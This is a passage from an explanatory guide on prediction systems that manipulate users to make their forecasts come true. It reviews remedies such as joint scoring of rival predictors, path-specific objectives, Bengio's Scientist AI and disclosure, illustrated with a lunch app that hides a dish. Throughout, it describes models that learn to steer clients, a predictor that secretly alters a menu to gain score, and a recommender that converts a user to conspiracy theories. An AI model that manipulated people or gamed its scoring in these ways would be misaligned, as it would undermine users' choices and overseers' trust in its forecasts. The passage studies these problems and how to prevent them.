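Historical records offer an easier way to get forecasts that had no effect on people's choices, because the new model did not exist when they chose. But an earlier model may have influenced those choices. Suppose the owner trains a new app on records from a year in which the old app hid the curry. The new app learns that Ana orders soup 90% of the time. If the owner then restores the ordinary menu, the forecast of 90% scores −0.984, and the easiest way to improve that score is to hide the curry again. An assessor should ask which menus and prices people saw when the training data was recorded.

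Even with clean data, the assessor has to test what the model does once people react to its forecasts, for instance with the paired questions about actions A and B.

### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson gets around the impossibility result for a single adviser by using at least two predictors and paying each for how much better it does than the others. If the client takes action *a* and the outcome is *o*, predictor *i* scores

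*S*<sub>*i*</sub> = *s*(*p*<sub>*i*,*a*</sub>, *o*) − (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> *s*(*p*<sub>*j*,*a*</sub>, *o*),

where *s* is an ordinary proper scoring rule, *n* is the number of predictors and *p*<sub>*i*,*a*</sub> is predictor *i*'s forecast for action *a*. The scores always add up to zero. An action with an easily predicted outcome raises everyone's ordinary score equally, so no predictor gains by getting the client to take it.

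In the earlier example, action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 25%. A single adviser gained 0.131 by forecasting a 20% chance of success for A. Now suppose the client has two advisers and considers only the more favourable forecast for each action.

| First predictor | Second predictor | Action taken | First predictor's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | A | 0 |
| Puts A at 20% | Honest | A | −0.223 |
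| Puts B at 60% | Honest | B | −0.253 |
| Puts A at 20% | Puts A at 20% | B | 0 |

Understating A no longer works, because the client sees the rival's forecast of 50% and takes A anyway. The dishonest predictor then scores 0.5 ln 0.2 + 0.5 ln 0.8 = −0.916, which is 0.223 less than its rival's −0.693. Overstating B misleads the client, but the predictor loses even more. If both understate A, the client takes B and neither predictor loses. But either could then gain 0.223 by telling the truth about A, so the arrangement is unstable.

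Hudson proves this in general for equilibria, which are sets of forecasts that no predictor could improve its score by changing alone. Honest forecasts from everyone are an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the client takes the best action and all the forecasts for it are honest. The proof has three steps:

1. In equilibrium, every predictor expects a score of zero. An honest predictor can never expect less than zero, whatever action the client takes, and the scores add up to zero.
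2. No forecast can make an action look better than the best action really is. If one did, the client would take an action that someone had overstated. Another predictor could forecast that action honestly without changing the client's choice, and would expect a score above zero, which contradicts the first step.
3. Nobody can understate the best action. If someone did, another predictor could forecast it honestly, the client would take it, and the honest predictor would again expect more than zero.

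The client can also average the forecasts instead of ignoring the less favourable ones. With two predictors, this works if the client's preferences meet a standard condition of rational choice. With three or more, one honest predictor may be unable to move the average far enough, so the result holds only if predictors can act as a group. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule removes the gain from interference, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

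Forecasts for actions that nobody takes are less reliable, because they aren't scored. A client can fix this by occasionally choosing at random among the actions it would find acceptable, whereas Chen and colleagues' scheme also required it to risk choosing terrible ones.

The actions also have to be specific. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast for each restaurant without saying what they would order. A predictor could then push them towards a cheap dish by forecasting that they won't enjoy the meal. Listing every dish at every restaurant prevents this but makes the list long. Hudson shows that the diner can search the list by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,024 options.

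#### The experiments

Hudson tested two versions of the rule in the small simulation where an unprotected model had learned to steer its client. In one, the model competed with an exact copy of itself. In the other, it made two slightly different forecasts by randomly switching off parts of its network. Under both versions, the model's forecasts became more accurate for all eight actions, and its client's results kept improving after the unprotected model's client had stopped improving.

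A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. The version with two different forecasts removed this behaviour faster and more fully than training that ignored the forecasts' influence on the client, a method similar to training on past data. Competition with an exact copy did about as well as that simpler method. Other scoring rules, more predictors and pretraining on historical data made no major difference.

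This is encouraging, but the simulation was very simple. The theory also assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and it can fail when one has information the others lack. Suppose one predictor secretly moves Ana's curry to the second page and forecasts 90% soup, while its rival still forecasts 60%. If Ana then orders soup 90% of the time, the first predictor scores −0.325 and the rival −0.551, so the secret change gives the first an advantage of 0.226. If the rival could see the menu, it would also forecast 90% and the advantage would vanish. Hudson thinks unequal information matters less when both predictors are part of one model, and found no dishonesty when the two forecasts differed slightly. An assessor should check that each predictor sees the menu, the prices and the messages, and should be wary of any predictor whose advantage comes mostly from changes it made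 itself.

### Influence that a system knows about but does not use

*Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* proposes that a system should know how it influences people but ignore that influence when choosing what to do, and leaves the exact definition for later. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) formalizes a similar idea.

They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's political beliefs are an example. The system gets no credit for effects on its reward that pass through the delicate part. Its designers proceed as follows:

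1. Decide which variables are delicate.
2. Choose a default, such as what a trusted or random recommender would do.
3. Estimate how the delicate variables would develop under the default.
4. Score each action as if they had developed that way, while letting its other effects count.

In a small illustration, a robot can walk the long way to an ice cream for a reward of 1 or take a short path for 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary system pushes the person into the river and takes the 10. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate, so their system calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, gains nothing by pushing, and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the system takes the short path, so it still responds to the person's position without trying to change it.

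Choosing the variables is harder for Ana's app. If only her tastes are delicate, the app still gains by hiding the curry, because that changes her order directly. Her order has to be protected too, which means scoring the forecast against what she would have ordered from the standard menu. Hiding the curry and forecasting 90% then scores −0.984, which is worse than the −0.673 for leaving the curry on the menu and forecasting 60%.

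Nobody can observe what Ana would have ordered, so this score is an estimate. Farquhar and colleagues note that, except for effects one step ahead, experiments alone can't identify such quantities, so designers have to add assumptions or use a simulator. As a shortcut, Farquhar and colleagues suggest holding the delicate variables at their current values, as Everitt and colleagues did with their frozen model of a user's opinions.

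The main objection is that an agent can still influence people after it loses the incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues show this themselves in Krueger's simulated news site, where they treat users' interests as the delicate part. Their method slowed the drift in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The interests still drifted because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end.

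Such a system is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Stability is hard to prove, though an example can disprove it. A recommender that only looks for the article a person will find most interesting could still radicalise them if such articles happen to be radicalising. The assessor needs to measure the drift under both the new system and the default, because the diagram can show only that the system has no incentive to cause it.

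### Which version of a person to serve

Many systems are designed to satisfy people as well as predict them. If such a system can change people's wishes, its designers have to decide which wishes count. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible answers. They conclude that each one either rewards unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable behaviour.

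Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him one anyway, he rates it −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates every later one +100. The obvious objective is the sum of the ratings he gives at each step. Showing him conspiracy theories for three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the best strategy under this objective is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues say that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks implicitly use this objective.

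Judging everything by Bob's original wishes protects him in this case. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his wishes, the same objective requires it to keep showing him conspiracy theories forever. Likewise, a therapy chatbot that served a user's original wishes might encourage unhealthy thinking that the user would otherwise have come to question. Making the system less far-sighted can reduce some incentives to influence people but create others.

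Another option is to allow influence only when it is clearly desirable from every point of view. This avoids converting Bob, but it can also rule out help that most people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues add that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems good, so the mathematics alone can't settle whether it is. For example, losing a bad habit and being glad of it might have the same structure as Bob's conversion.

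The comparison covers eight objectives and doesn't rule out a better one. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count. For an assessor, this means that any remedy with a baseline, including penalties on preference shift, contains a judgement about which changes are welcome. The owner should write that judgement down where users can dispute it.

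### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Instead of correcting a predictor's incentives one at a time, developers could try to build one that has no goals at all. Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher at the nonprofit LawZero, and others proposed such a system in 2025 under the name Scientist AI. As Bengio and colleagues describe it in 2026, it has three main parts:

- A first stage rewrites the training data to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The system should then learn to explain what people say instead of imitating it.
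- The predictor estimates how probable each statement is, given a fixed set of data. No part of its training rewards it for what happens after anyone uses its answers.
- Separate code, which people can inspect, decides which answers to release. It withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would make a specified harm too much more likely.

The design also handles forecasts that affect what they predict. The predictor can estimate what would happen if the system released a given forecast, and the code looks for a fixed point, meaning a forecast that would still be accurate after its release. In the bank example, it must choose among 10%, 60% and 90% by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm, which would favour 10%. This is much better than letting an arbitrary first guess determine what happens to the bank. But whoever writes the criteria is choosing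 whether there will be a run on the bank, so an assessor has to examine the criteria as a form of influence.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar error, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Neither number can be calculated directly in practice, but Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes and nothing in training rewards them.

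The paper illustrates this with a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge the safety of 100 replies to each. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. The paper offers this figure only to give a sense of scale, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence seems especially doubtful for steering. A predictor can make thousands of coordinated errors by following one simple rule, such as slightly exaggerating the probability of whichever dish is more likely to be chosen, so such predictors may not be rare.

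The 2026 paper sets requirements for rewriting the training data but does not yet give a finished algorithm, and it acknowledges that outsiders would find it hard to test whether training ignored consequences. As an experiment, it suggests training predictors from many random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but a search that found none would not prove it.

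According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger systems built around the predictor, which make up much of what an assessor worries about. For example, an honest predictor could still tell the lunch app's owner how many soup orders hiding the curry would produce. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls around it. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* goes further, arguing that the method would fall short in both theory and practice, and that even a successful version would run into the same kinds of failure as AI agents.

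### Telling people what the system knows

Disclosure informs the person instead of changing the predictor. For example, one reader of Armstrong's essay wanted the butler to tell Petrov about breakfast. For Ana, the useful disclosure is "curry is on page two, and customers who don't see it usually order soup", because she can act on it at once. A notice saying only that the app uses her data to predict her choices gives her nothing to act on, and Naito and Shirado's experiments suggest that the notice itself could influence her.

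Another reader of *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* imagines a clairvoyant who wants to talk Petrov out of passing on the report. The two first agree that the clairvoyant may fairly appeal to how Petrov would feel about imaginary situations, but may not use insults to shame him. Ana could similarly let the app recommend dishes but forbid it to hide any. This gives her more control than a notice does, provided she can refuse without losing the service.

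Disclosure leaves the gain from steering in place, and it works only if people read the notice, understand it and can go elsewhere. An assessor can test the notice by showing it to a random half of the customers while the curry is on the second page. If soup's share of orders falls from 90% towards 60% among those who see the notice, it has given them back some of their choices. If the share stays near 90%, either the notice isn't working or the customers don't mind. The assessor can find out which by asking them what they wanted beforehand.

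### Measuring again

After any remedy, the assessor should repeat the comparison of live and silent prediction. If the app no longer steers customers, its live accuracy may fall, which is a good sign if its silent accuracy holds up. New customers give a cleaner test, because the old menus have not shaped their habits.

Showing that an effect is gone takes far more people than finding it did. Detecting the rise in soup orders from 60% to 90% took 29 customers per group, but detecting a remaining rise of 2 points equally reliably would take about 9,300 per group.

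Even after a successful repair, the owner can still put pressure on Ana by charging whatever surcharge on curry earns the most. Only limits on what the owner may charge, or another place to eat, would change that. The last column of the table therefore covers prices, pay and credit terms that an operator sets to make money.

| Remedy | What people see and believe | Forecasts that bring about choices | Economic pressure by the operator |
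|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring only unread forecasts | Removes the gain if scored days also have a standard menu | Removes the gain | Untouched |
| Training only on past data | Removes the gain during training, but old steering may be in the data | The same | Untouched |
| Joint scoring | Removes the gain if every predictor sees the same menu | Removes the gain for forecasts about each possible action; the theorem doesn't cover forecasts of the choice itself | Untouched |
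| Path-specific objectives | Remove the gain for the variables named as delicate; side effects remain | Remove the gain if people's reactions are named as delicate | Untouched |
| Non-agentic predictor | Intended to remove the predictor's own motive; the operator can still use its forecasts to steer | Leaves the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts to audited code | Untouched |
| Disclosure | Makes the influence visible, but the gain remains | May help people resist, or influence them itself | Makes it visible, but people may still have to pay |
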